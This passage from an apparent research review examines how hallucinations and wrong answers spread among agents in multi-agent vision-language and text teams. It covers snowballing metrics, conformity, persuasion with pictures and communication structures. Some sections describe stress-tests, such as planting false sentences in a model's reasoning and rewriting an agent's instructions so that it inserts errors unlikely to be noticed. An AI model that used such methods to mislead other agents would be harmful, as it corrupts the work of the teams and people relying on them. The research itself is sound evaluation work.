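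The contrast may arise because links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. A densely connected team may correct more mistakes but spread the remaining ones further. The team with the best snowballing score was also wrong most often, so that score alone is not enough to choose a structure.

The score also does not reliably distinguish errors passed between agents from errors that agents make separately because of a shared cause. GPT-5's instructions include the task, the image, the agent's output and the correct answer, but not the earlier messages, so it cannot judge whether an agent inherited a mistake or made it independently. Yu and colleagues define dᵢ only as the "hallucination propagation distance" and do not explain how they traced an error through the team.

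It is also unclear which statements the score covers. The circular team answered 91% of the POPE questions correctly but had a snowballing score of 29.1. Either GPT-5 found many false details in messages that led to correct answers, or the average covers only some of the questions. The choice of judge seems to matter less. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on POPE, more than 94% of the discrepancies between the two judges were below 10%.

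### Passing part of the image along

Their remedy, ViF (for "visual flow"), sends visual information alongside the text:

1. It selects the unimodal vision tokens from the previous agent, about 2% of the total at the recommended setting.
2. A small added network combines these tokens with the instructions, so that they reflect what the task is about.
3. The next agent receives them between its own vision tokens and its instructions.
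4. In the middle layers, ViF sharpens the differences in attention and moves some of it from instruction tokens and little-used vision tokens to the other vision tokens. In the deep layers it moves attention back towards the instructions.

With six base models in four structures, ViF improved results across the eight benchmarks by a relative average of 2.4% to 3.8%, or a few points at most. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B in the circular team, POPE accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.3% and the HallBench score from 53.1 to 55.7. The average snowballing score fell much more, by 34% in layered teams and 40% in circular ones. Teams with ViF also kept improving as Yu and colleagues added turns.

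ViF slowed LLaVA-NeXT-7B teams by 8% to 13% and teams using the 34-billion-parameter version by less than 4%. Yu and colleagues also had to train the added network and then fine-tune the language model with it, so an operator cannot simply add ViF to a model available only through a provider's interface.

Five existing methods that reduce hallucinations in single models all lowered the circular team's average benchmark score, by 0.5% to 2.6%. Three cut the snowballing score slightly, but MemVR, which feeds visual information back into the model when it is uncertain, raised it by 18%. A method that reduces one model's hallucinations may therefore do little for a team, or even worsen its results.

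ViF's relayed tokens seem to help more by drawing the next agent's attention to the relevant part of the image than by restoring visual details lost in the messages. That agent already has the whole image, so the tokens mostly duplicate information it could have obtained itself.

### False text, or just more text?

Yu and colleagues attribute snowballing to agents that rely too heavily on earlier text. But agents in later turns also have more text to read, and length alone can reduce attention to an image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, explain why. Let Z_V be the combined weight of all vision tokens before the model scales the weights to add up to one, and Z_T the combined weight of all text tokens. The image's share of attention is then

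Z_V / (Z_V + Z_T)

The number of vision tokens is fixed, so Z_V has an upper limit, while Z_T grows with every relevant word. If text tokens carry at least some minimum weight on average, the image's share must eventually fall roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, whether or not the text is true.

They tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by asking it to describe photos in extreme detail, as if for a painter who could not see them. The model worked alone. Its attention to the image fell at about the predicted rate, until the text outweighed the image by nearly a hundred to one. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) likewise found that a model attended less to the image when its reasoning was longer.

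The same formula fits the team measurements surprisingly well. The text in these teams grew roughly linearly with the number of turns, so if only length mattered, the ratio of attention on the text to attention on the image should rise by about the same amount each turn. The image's share of 0.165 in the first turn means that the text received about 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 9.1 in the tenth turn and 14.9 in the twentieth, rising by about 0.45 per turn at first and 0.58 per turn later. The calculation is rough, because the shares are averages over many layers and Yu and colleagues do not report the length of the text at each turn, but length could account for most of the fall in attention to the image.

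Low attention to the image tends to accompany mistakes. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found markedly more hallucinations among the 30% of tokens that a model generated with the least attention to the image. This is only an association, and a model may attend less to the image because it has already started to hallucinate.

Several single-model experiments show that content matters too. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a single round of misleading text that contradicted the image cut performance by more than 48% on average. One round probably adds too little text for dilution to explain the drop. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), hallucination-free reasoning almost always led to hallucination-free answers, although easy images may account for both.

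Even harmless text can lower performance by more than its length alone would explain. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), adding unrelated Wikipedia sentences to questions about images generally lowered performance, and lowered it further when the prompt suggested that the sentences might concern the image. The effect appeared at every length tested. A message from another agent normally comes with the same suggestion of relevance, so it could distract the agent receiving it even if it contains no errors.

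### When a model looks again

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in six-turn conversations about photos, in which a simulated user questions one model. The third question assumes a false detail, such as an object that is not in the photo. The fourth refers to this detail as "it" or "they", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives the share of correct responses.

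| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 57.0% | 9.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 51.0% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 46.7% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 76.4% |

Most of the models did best in the sixth turn, when the conversation was longest, so length had not made the image unusable, at least over six turns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false history suppresses the visual information without erasing it.

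However, the turns are not strictly comparable because each uses a different kind of question. Even the better models scored only 33% to 39% in the second turn, before the false premise appeared. A fairer test would compare answers to the sixth question with and without the instruction to look again.

The differences between models are easier to interpret because all of them answered the same questions. Qwen3-VL-32B nearly matched Kimi K2.5 in the first and third turns but fell to 9.4% in the fifth, where Kimi K2.5 still scored 65.2%. A model can thus reject a false premise when it first appears and accept it two turns later. Kimi K2.5's fifth-turn score shows that this is not inevitable, so results from LLaVA-NeXT-7B may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

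### What the ViF ablations rule out

Ablations, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, rule out some simple explanations of ViF's success. ViF brought only a marginal improvement when a single agent worked alone, so most of its benefit depends on having several turns, rather than on the extra training producing a better model.

The choice of visual tokens clearly matters, because other kinds of added visual information helped little or lowered the score. The untreated team scored 53.1 on HallBench, and the team given the selected unimodal tokens scored 55.7. When Yu and colleagues replaced those tokens with averaged features of the whole image, the score fell to 46.7. Features of whole objects, which a separate segmentation program picked out, gave 53.4.

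When Yu and colleagues kept the relayed tokens but left the attention weights unchanged, POPE accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.9%. This is better evidence that attention plays a causal role than the decline over turns, because they intervened on attention directly.

But these ablations don't show whether mistakes grow because the text is false or because it is long. Extra image tokens and more attention to the image should help in either case. Removing three quarters of the relayed tokens left POPE accuracy at 91.7%, above the 91.0% for the team without the method. There is no result for a model with the same training and no relayed tokens, so part of the gain could come from training that helps a model cope with long prompts.

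Yu and colleagues came closer to testing transmission when they gave agents a partly masked or entirely wrong image at some point in turns two to four, then followed the team to turn 20. Teams with ViF recovered better than teams without it, but the researchers did not compare connected agents with agents working alone.

An experiment could separate the effects of length and content in the earlier messages by keeping their length constant and varying what they contain. One group of agents would read a false description of the image, another a true one, and a third unrelated text. If attention fell equally in all three groups, length would explain the fall. If the first group made many more mistakes than the others, the false content would explain the extra mistakes. *Back to the Question* (2026) used a similar control for distracting images, replacing them with black images of the same size.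 It found that 69% to 81% of the damage came from what the images showed and the rest from the longer input.

### Shorter messages and a shared memory

A later paper by much the same group, *Dual Latent Memory for Visual Multi-agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares different kinds of message and bears more directly on the question of length. Its teams used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and answered questions from MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test about images. Accuracy rose from 84.8% in the first turn to 86.6% in the third, but from the sixth turn on it was below that of a single agent. The total number of tokens grew from 557 to 5,241 in the fifth turn and 16,840 in the tenth. Tokens increased ninefold over the first five turns and about threefold over the next five, which is slower than the exponential growth the paper describes.

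They attribute the decline to detail that is lost when agents communicate in words, a loss that accumulates from turn to turn. Their comparison of message types does not support this very well. When agents passed on their complete output, accuracy was up 0.7% in the second turn but down 3.8% in the tenth. When they passed on only their conclusions, which discards far more information, accuracy improved by 0.5% to 1.1% throughout.

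Too much text would explain this result better than lost information, because the complete messages should have done better if lost information were the main problem. The spread of false descriptions could also explain it, because a message with only a conclusion leaves out any mistaken details that led to it. In either case, when every agent has the image, sending only conclusions may be safer than sending everything, at least over many turns.

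One proposed solution, L²-VMAS, replaces most of the text agents exchange with two shared "latent" memories, which hold the models' internal vectors instead of words. One stores image features at three levels of detail, and the other stores pieces of earlier agents' reasoning. An agent consults them only when it becomes unusually uncertain about its next word. A small trained component then chooses between the two memories, and the agent receives an extract compressed to eight vectors. The base model needs no further training.

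Across five base models, L²-VMAS raised average accuracy by a relative 2.7% to 5.4% over teams that exchanged text, while using 21% to 45% fewer tokens. With four of the five base models, the text-based teams still beat the single model on average, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Their token counts on MMBench match those of five turns. Extra turns lowered performance mainly when there were many.

L²-VMAS does not isolate the visual part of the problem either. Removing the image memory, which gives agents another copy of the image, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 0.8 points. Removing the reasoning memory, a compact record of earlier reasoning, lowered it by 2.1. The losses were closer on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about images, at 1.9 points without the image memory and 1.5 without the reasoning memory.

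## When does an agent give up a correct answer for a colleague's wrong one?

An agent is most likely to give up a correct answer when several colleagues agree on the same wrong one, or when a colleague argues plausibly for it. But a changed answer is weak evidence of conformity, because in a controlled study of text-only agents, more than a third of answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone. When agents did adopt a colleague's answer, they corrected an error slightly more often than they introduced one. Experiments with images mostly test single VLMs, and show that false text can often make a model answer wrongly about a picture it reads correctly without that text.

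### Some answers change anyway

Suppose an agent reads a speed limit as 30, learns that a colleague read 80, and then answers 80. It may have deferred to the colleague, or it may have been so unsure that being asked again would have changed its answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*.

Five GPT-4o agents, working with text only, each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Complete data were available for 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered these questions again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time. It reconsidered alone, read the other agents' answers, or read both their answers and their reasons. This gave 5,200 cases per condition.

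| Second answer given after | Answers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Reading peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Reading answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Accuracy on these questions was 36.9% at the start, so nearly 60% of the eventual improvement came without any messages.

To measure adoption, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. The agent changed its answer 2,436 times in total after reading its peers' answers, so counting every change as conformity would have overstated conformity by a factor of 2.5.

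The control is imperfect because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and some that kept their answer might have changed it on another try. The prompt's wording also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Rates also vary widely between models, so each model needs its own baseline. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

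### Corrections and new errors

Of the 960 adopted answers, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents had fewer opportunities to correct an error than to abandon a correct answer. Of the 1,466 agents that started out right and would have stayed right alone, 20% gave up their answer for a peer's wrong one. Another 1,811 agents started out wrong. Of these, 891 had no peer with the correct answer, and 38% of the other 920 adopted the correct answer.

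Part of that gap arises because agents with correct answers usually had more peers supporting them. After adjusting for the number of supporting peers, Hao and colleagues put harmful adoption at 24.4% and beneficial adoption at 33.1%, so GPT-4o agents were somewhat selective about which answers they adopted. When peers also gave reasons, both rates rose by about the same amount, to 32.1% and 40.4%.

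The number of peers on each side had a much larger effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers constructed four peers' answers and varied how many were correct. The agent was right in 5.6% of cases when no peer was correct, and in only 14.0% when one was correct and the other three agreed on a wrong answer. Its accuracy rose to 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading one another's reasons corrected 107 group answers but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

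Telling agents to judge independently did not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues used the pattern of first answers to predict which agents were likely to switch, then gave the most susceptible fifth this instruction. Harmful adoption in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction helped by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching, but teams in actual use would not have an answer key to make that selection.

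### When errors shrink along a chain

An agent answering a multiple-choice question can only keep or replace its answer, but in a longer text it can adopt some claims, correct others and leave some out. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through 500 text-only chains of agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written.

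They broke every response into single factual claims and gave each a score based on reference facts and a model's judgement. The average is the response's hallucination score, from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The *amplification factor* compares the two ends of the chain:

A = (last agent's hallucination score) / (first agent's hallucination score)

The amplification factor is the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's, so a factor below 1 means that hallucination shrank along the chain. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, a factor of 0.64. The paper's averages for each model imply a score of about 0.352 for the middle agent, so the score fell to about 83% of its previous value at the first handover and to about 77% at the second. In two-agent chains, the factor was 0.84.

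Errors shrank on average in both kinds of chain, but the design makes the cause hard to identify. The averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama also had the lowest hallucination score of the three, so the decline may partly reflect which model wrote last. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending in Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending in GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. Even the higher scores are well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, which suggests that reading earlier drafts helped.

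Rewriting can help even without other agents, much as reconsidering alone helped the agents in Hao et al. A single model scored 0.371 when it revised its own draft and 0.418 when it did not, where lower is better. This reduction is about a third of what the three-agent chains achieved.

Agents corrected 35% of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked from one agent to the next, and made another 19% less wrong. They left 21% as hallucinations and made 7% worse. They also deleted 11%, and distorted or needlessly removed a true claim in 4% of cases. These deletions and distortions help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved, since a chain can reduce its errors partly by making fewer claims.

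The models made most of these errors themselves, and the errors were not tailored to persuade the next agent. An amplification factor below 1 therefore does not guarantee that a chain would weaken a deliberate falsehood.

### False text against a clear picture

An agent that can see the image seems to have a better defence, since it can check a colleague's claim against the picture. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) provides the strongest test of whether VLMs do this. It planted one false sentence at the start of a model's own written reasoning, such as a statement that a cap was red when the image showed a black one, then let the model continue freely with the image still available.

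They tested ten open-weight reasoning models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both with no planted sentence and with a true one. As a control, they planted a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Material | Neutral sentence | False sentence, evidence in image | False sentence, evidence in text |
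|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 94% | 78% | 87% |

The last column comes from versions in which a written passage replaced the image. With photographs, the models were much better at rejecting the false sentence when checking it against text. The gap was smaller for charts and mathematics, where a false number may conflict with other figures. In a photograph, a false detail such as a red cap instead of a black one is just as plausible as the true one. Results on photographs ranged from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Models that accepted the false claim still attended to the relevant object but almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning.

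The sentence appeared to be the model's own, so the 50% does not measure how often an agent adopts a colleague's claim. When Lyu et al. moved the sentence to the user's prompt, some models resisted it better and others worse. The result may still matter for teams, since an agent that repeats a colleague's claim in its reasoning is in much the same position.

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* tests something closer to a conversation between agents. A simulated user contradicted 11 VLMs on 920 questions that all of them had answered correctly. One misleading message cut accuracy by nearly half, with results ranging from 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not test what happens when the user merely asks again, so some answers might have changed anyway. But asking again is unlikely to explain most of a drop this large on questions that were easy for every model.

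### Why text often wins

When an image and a passage conflict, which one a VLM follows seems to depend on how clear each is, not just on a preference for text. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. Blurring the image moved the models towards the passage's answer, and replacing words in the passage moved them towards the image's.

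A simple formula predicted most of the variation:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the model's preference for the passage's answer over the image's, measured in log-odds (zero means no preference). The terms e_T and e_V are the evidence the model draws from the text alone and from the image alone, and e_V is normally negative because the image supports the other answer. The weights β_T and β_V show how much the model relies on each source when it has both, and π₀ is its preference from the question alone.

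Text can have more influence than an image even in a model that gives images more weight. For Qwen3.5-4B on photographs of real-world scenes, the text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passage stated its answer outright while the model had to interpret the picture. The model gave the text 0.675 times the weight it gave the image. Multiplying the two gives 1.94, so the text had nearly twice the influence. On scanned documents the product was 0.95, so the image had slightly more influence.

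On scanned documents, a mild blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the answer in the image to the conflicting answer in the text passage. This suggests that an agent on a team should be easier to mislead with a false message when its photo is blurred, even if neither the blur nor the message would have been enough alone.

Following the text is sometimes the right response. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) argues that a model should trust a clear document over an image it can barely see, but not over a clear image that the document merely contradicts. A test that counts every answer taken from the text as a failure would penalise sensible behaviour. It may also count a model's general preference for one answer as trust in the text. To tell these apart, the paper proposes swapping which answer the text supports and which the image supports.

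### When the persuader brings the picture

In these experiments the model could use the image as evidence to resist persuasion, but a persuader can also supply a picture that supports its own claim. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six VLMs in 450 scenarios, split equally between commercial choices (such as where to buy coffee), opinions and behaviour, and misinformation. Only the misinformation scenarios directly test whether a model gives up a correct answer, because each began with a check that the model held the true belief.

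The persuader sent prepared messages and did not adapt to the replies, so every model faced comparable pressure. Each message contained text alone, text with a caption describing a picture, or text with the picture itself. The commercial and behavioural conversations lasted six turns, and the misinformation conversations lasted ten.

Qiu and colleagues measured persuasion in two ways. GPT-4o rated the model's expressed agreement from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as convinced. Alternatively, they took the probabilities that the model assigned to its original option and the persuader's option, and counted it as convinced once the persuader's option was more likely. Both measures feed into a score that rewards early and strong persuasion:

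PDCG = P / T

T is the turn at which the model is first convinced, and P is either the agreement rating divided by 5 or the probability of the persuader's option. A model that is never convinced scores 0. One that reaches an agreement rating of 4 in the second turn scores 0.8 / 2, or 0.4. A second version of the score penalises late persuasion less. The table gives the results for misinformation, using probabilities for P.

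| Model | Text | Text and caption | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.273 |

Adding pictures made the false claims more persuasive for every model and, on average, more than doubled the score. Captions produced only about a third of that increase, so describing the scene in words explains only part of the effect. However, the researchers adjusted the text to fit each picture, and some pictures were infographics or screenshots of online discussions that could contain further arguments. A control with irrelevant pictures would have shown how much the pictures' content mattered.

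The effect of pictures also depended on the model's role. In the commercial scenarios, pictures raised GPT-4o's score by 0.148 when it played a character in the conversation, but this advantage disappeared when it acted as an assistant bound to a user's stated preference. A later version of the study, *Seeing is Believing?*, measures what the models do through function calls as well as what they say. It again finds that pictures make messages more persuasive, and that more capable models resist harmless persuasion better but are more susceptible to adversarial messages with pictures.

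### Reasons, repetition and confidence

Hao and colleagues tested the effect of reasons directly by showing a text-only agent one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varying how the peer presented it. The agent had been assigned the correct answer. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o agents had already proved susceptible. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

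| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and text that does not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible argument. Empty text that resembled reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer but DeepSeek less likely, so length alone cannot explain the pattern. However, the plausible arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the empty text, so it is unclear how much their quality contributed. Because of how the questions were selected, these rates are not suitable estimates for ordinary debates, and they make GPT-4o look worse than the other two models.

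Arguments also lowered VLMs' accuracy. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, average accuracy after one message was 43.5% when the user gave a seemingly logical argument, 50.9% when they simply insisted, 51.3% when they claimed expertise and 61.5% when they appealed to emotion. But GPT-4o was more vulnerable to insistence (26.4% accuracy, compared with 79.6% after an argument), while Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable to argument (10.5%, compared with 59.3% after insistence). Further rounds of persuasion lowered accuracy again, but most of the drop came in the first round.

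Hearing the same answer from several colleagues is another form of repetition, and Hao and colleagues found that it had a large effect on text-only agents. The order in which they listed the peers' answers had little effect, although another study, MINT, found that speaking order affects whether agents adopt a peer's answer.

High initial confidence often fails to protect an agent's answer. Lyu and colleagues found that on photographs where a model gave its answer a probability above 99%, it recovered from the false sentence in only 47.5% of cases. In Hao and colleagues' text-only teams, the number of peers on each side predicted harmful adoption better than the agent's confidence did. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) add that models often express high confidence in wrong reasoning, so giving confident agents more influence in a debate may spread their errors.

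A stronger stated preference reduced persuasion in Qiu and colleagues' commercial scenarios. They told each model how likely its character was to favour the original option. Raising that likelihood from 30% to 90% lowered the average persuasion score by about 0.10, both with text alone and with pictures. They conclude that pictures weaken the effect of a strong preference, but the drop with pictures was smaller only relative to the starting score, which was higher than with text alone.

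The false text in all these image experiments came from a simulated user, a passage, a scripted persuader or the model's own reasoning, rather than from a colleague. Hao et al.'s design would transfer easily to messages between agents. A VLM agent would look at the same photo again under three conditions: with no message, after reading a colleague's wrong answer, and after reading that answer with a false description of the photo. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the colleague's answer matters, and comparing the last two would show what the description adds.

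## Does the communication structure limit or amplify the damage?

The communication structure can limit or amplify the damage, and no common structure was safest in every test. When researchers put one faulty agent into each of six text-only systems, hierarchies lost the least accuracy and chains lost the most, but those systems differed in much more than who reads whom. Teams with fewer links spread fewer errors, but also fewer corrections. In tests with harmful requests, the riskiest structure varied with the kind of task. The outcome depends heavily on where the fault is, which agent decides, what the task is and what each agent can see. Very few of these experiments gave the agents images.

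### A link can carry an error or a correction

Suppose five agents, A to E, pass an answer along a chain, and each adopts a wrong answer from the agent before it with probability 0.6. An agent that adopts the error keeps it, and one that rejects it passes on the correct answer. An error that starts *k* links from the end reaches E with probability 0.6ᵏ, which is 0.6 for an error starting at D and 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, for one starting at A, four links away. If the fault is equally likely to strike any of the five agents, including E itself, the team ends up wrong 46% of the time.

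The chain weakens corrections in the same way. If only A notices an important detail, and each agent passes it on with probability 0.6, E learns of it with probability 0.13.

The central agent (the hub) in a star is one link away from every other agent, as is every agent in a fully connected mesh. The table compares these two structures with the chain.

| Team of five | Faulty agent | Who decides | Chance of a wrong decision |
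|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A | E | 13% |
| Chain | D | E | 60% |
| Star | Hub | Hub | 100% |
| Star | Hub | Majority vote | 82% |
| Mesh whose agents follow the majority | Any one | Majority vote | 0% |

The 82% figure is based on the assumption that the other four agents each adopt the hub's error independently with probability 0.6. The error wins the vote if at least two of them adopt it. In the mesh, each of the four correct agents reads one wrong answer and three right ones, so the error does not spread.

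Without that rule, the mesh's links would not protect it. If its agents each adopted the wrong answer with probability 0.6 regardless of what else they read, the vote would go wrong 82% of the time, as in the star. The rule can also spread errors. If three of the five agents misread the same blurred photo in the same way, the two that read it correctly will each see three wrong answers and one right one, and switch. The vote would have been wrong anyway, but the switch makes it unanimous.

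Real agents seem to fall between these two rules. Hao and colleagues' text-only GPT-4o agents usually, but not always, sided with a three-to-one majority of their peers.

*AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted traceable items in text-based teams to measure how much good information each communication structure loses. With GPT-4.1 mini, 96% to 100% of the items survived in fully connected teams and other teams where agents could send messages directly to their destination. Only 78% survived in branching trees, and 50% in graphs where several branches converge on one agent. A supervisor who merges several reports may therefore filter out a false one, but may also drop a correct detail that appears in only one of them. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in VLM teams, where the structure with the least snowballing usually had the worst accuracy.

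*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines whether, for a given number of agents, any communication graph is reliable enough without faults and also stops errors from spreading. It adds that changing the graph normally changes how much the agents communicate. Unless researchers fix a communication budget, comparing a sparse team with a dense one also compares less text with more.

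### One faulty agent in six systems

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared chains, "flat" teams whose agents all talk to one another, and hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent directs or judges the others. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing text-only systems, two for each structure.

Two methods introduced the errors, AutoTransform and AutoInject. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's standing instructions so that the agent does its normal job but adds errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before other agents read them. By default, it corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. Only AutoInject is a response perturbation in the strict sense, because AutoTransform changes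 the agent that writes the response.

| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | All four |
| Chain | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester | Programming |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User | All four |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant | Programming |
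| Hierarchy | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge | All four |
| Hierarchy | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic | All four |

The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

On average, hierarchies lost 5.5%, flat teams 10.5% and chains 23.7%. These figures appear to be points on a scale from 0 to 100, not relative drops. Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures. The published version is also inconsistent, because its conclusion lists losses for hierarchies of 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, which cannot average 5.5%.

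The three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both methods of introducing faults, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one model or one kind of fault. But every comparison used the same six systems, two for each structure, so the ranking could reflect those particular systems rather than the structures themselves.

One difference between the systems is whether another agent duplicates the faulty agent's work. MAD's judge reads two debaters who have tackled the same problem, whereas the faulty coder in Self-collaboration is the team's only coder. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. A chain could have such an agent too, if two coders worked on each problem and the tester compared their programs.

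The averages may also favour the hierarchies. Faults did the most damage in programming, where they lowered scores by 22.6 points on average, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging replies and 4.7 in translation. One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only programming, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. If every task had the same weight throughout, the average loss over the three structures would equal the average loss over the four tasks. The average is 13.3 points over the structures but 10.6 over the tasks, so programming probably has more weight in the comparison of structures. That would make chains and flat teams look worse than they are.

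A system's tools can matter as much as its communication structure. Semantic errors cut Self-collaboration's programming score from 76.2 to 40.9 with GPT-3.5, but syntax errors had very little effect. The system runs its code through an external compiler, which catches syntax errors regardless of which agents read each other's messages.

Some teams did better with injected errors than without them. MAD's score for judging replies rose by as much as 12.1%. In one programming example, AutoInject added an error below a line that was already wrong. Camel's second agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both errors while making it. An obvious error can prompt a check that the team would otherwise have skipped. This fits another result, in which three systems recovered somewhat when Huang and colleagues raised the share of corrupted lines from 40% to 60%.

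It seems safe to conclude that a chain in which nobody duplicates the coder's work is fragile. The evidence that a hierarchical graph by itself protects a team is much weaker.

### Adding and removing links

The effect of structure is easier to isolate when the agents stay the same and only the links change. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using six GPT-3.5 agents that answered questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They started with every agent reading the outputs of all the agents before it, then removed links at random until only a chain remained.

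They tested harmful and helpful changes separately. For the harmful test, they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. For the helpful test, they took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the correct answer. Their score for a graph with N agents is

TCTE = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ / √dᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if changing agent *i*'s output changes whether the team's final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the number of links agent *i* has. TCTE stands for "total counterfactual topology effect", and a higher score means a single agent has more influence on the result.

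Both errors and corrections spread more in the fully connected team than in the chain, as the worked example would suggest. A wrong agent had the most influence in the fully connected team, and up to 19% less in the chain. A correct agent had the least influence in the chain, and 10.5% more in the fully connected team.

The formula probably hides much of the difference, because it divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links. Every agent in the full graph has five links, which gives a weight of 0.45. In the chain, the two end agents have one link and the other four have two, so the average weight is 0.80. If the reported percentages are relative, and agents within each graph have roughly equal influence, removing the weights implies that a wrong agent changed the final answer about 2.2 times as often in the full graph as in the chain, and a correct agent about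 twice as often. This estimate is rough, because agents near the end of a chain probably have more influence than those at the start, but it suggests that density magnified the two effects by similar amounts.

The most accurate teams had an intermediate number of links. Shen and colleagues infer that the ideal graph has many links around accurate agents and few around unreliable ones. This is sensible if the designer knows in advance which agents are reliable, but a team that knew this could also ignore the unreliable agents.

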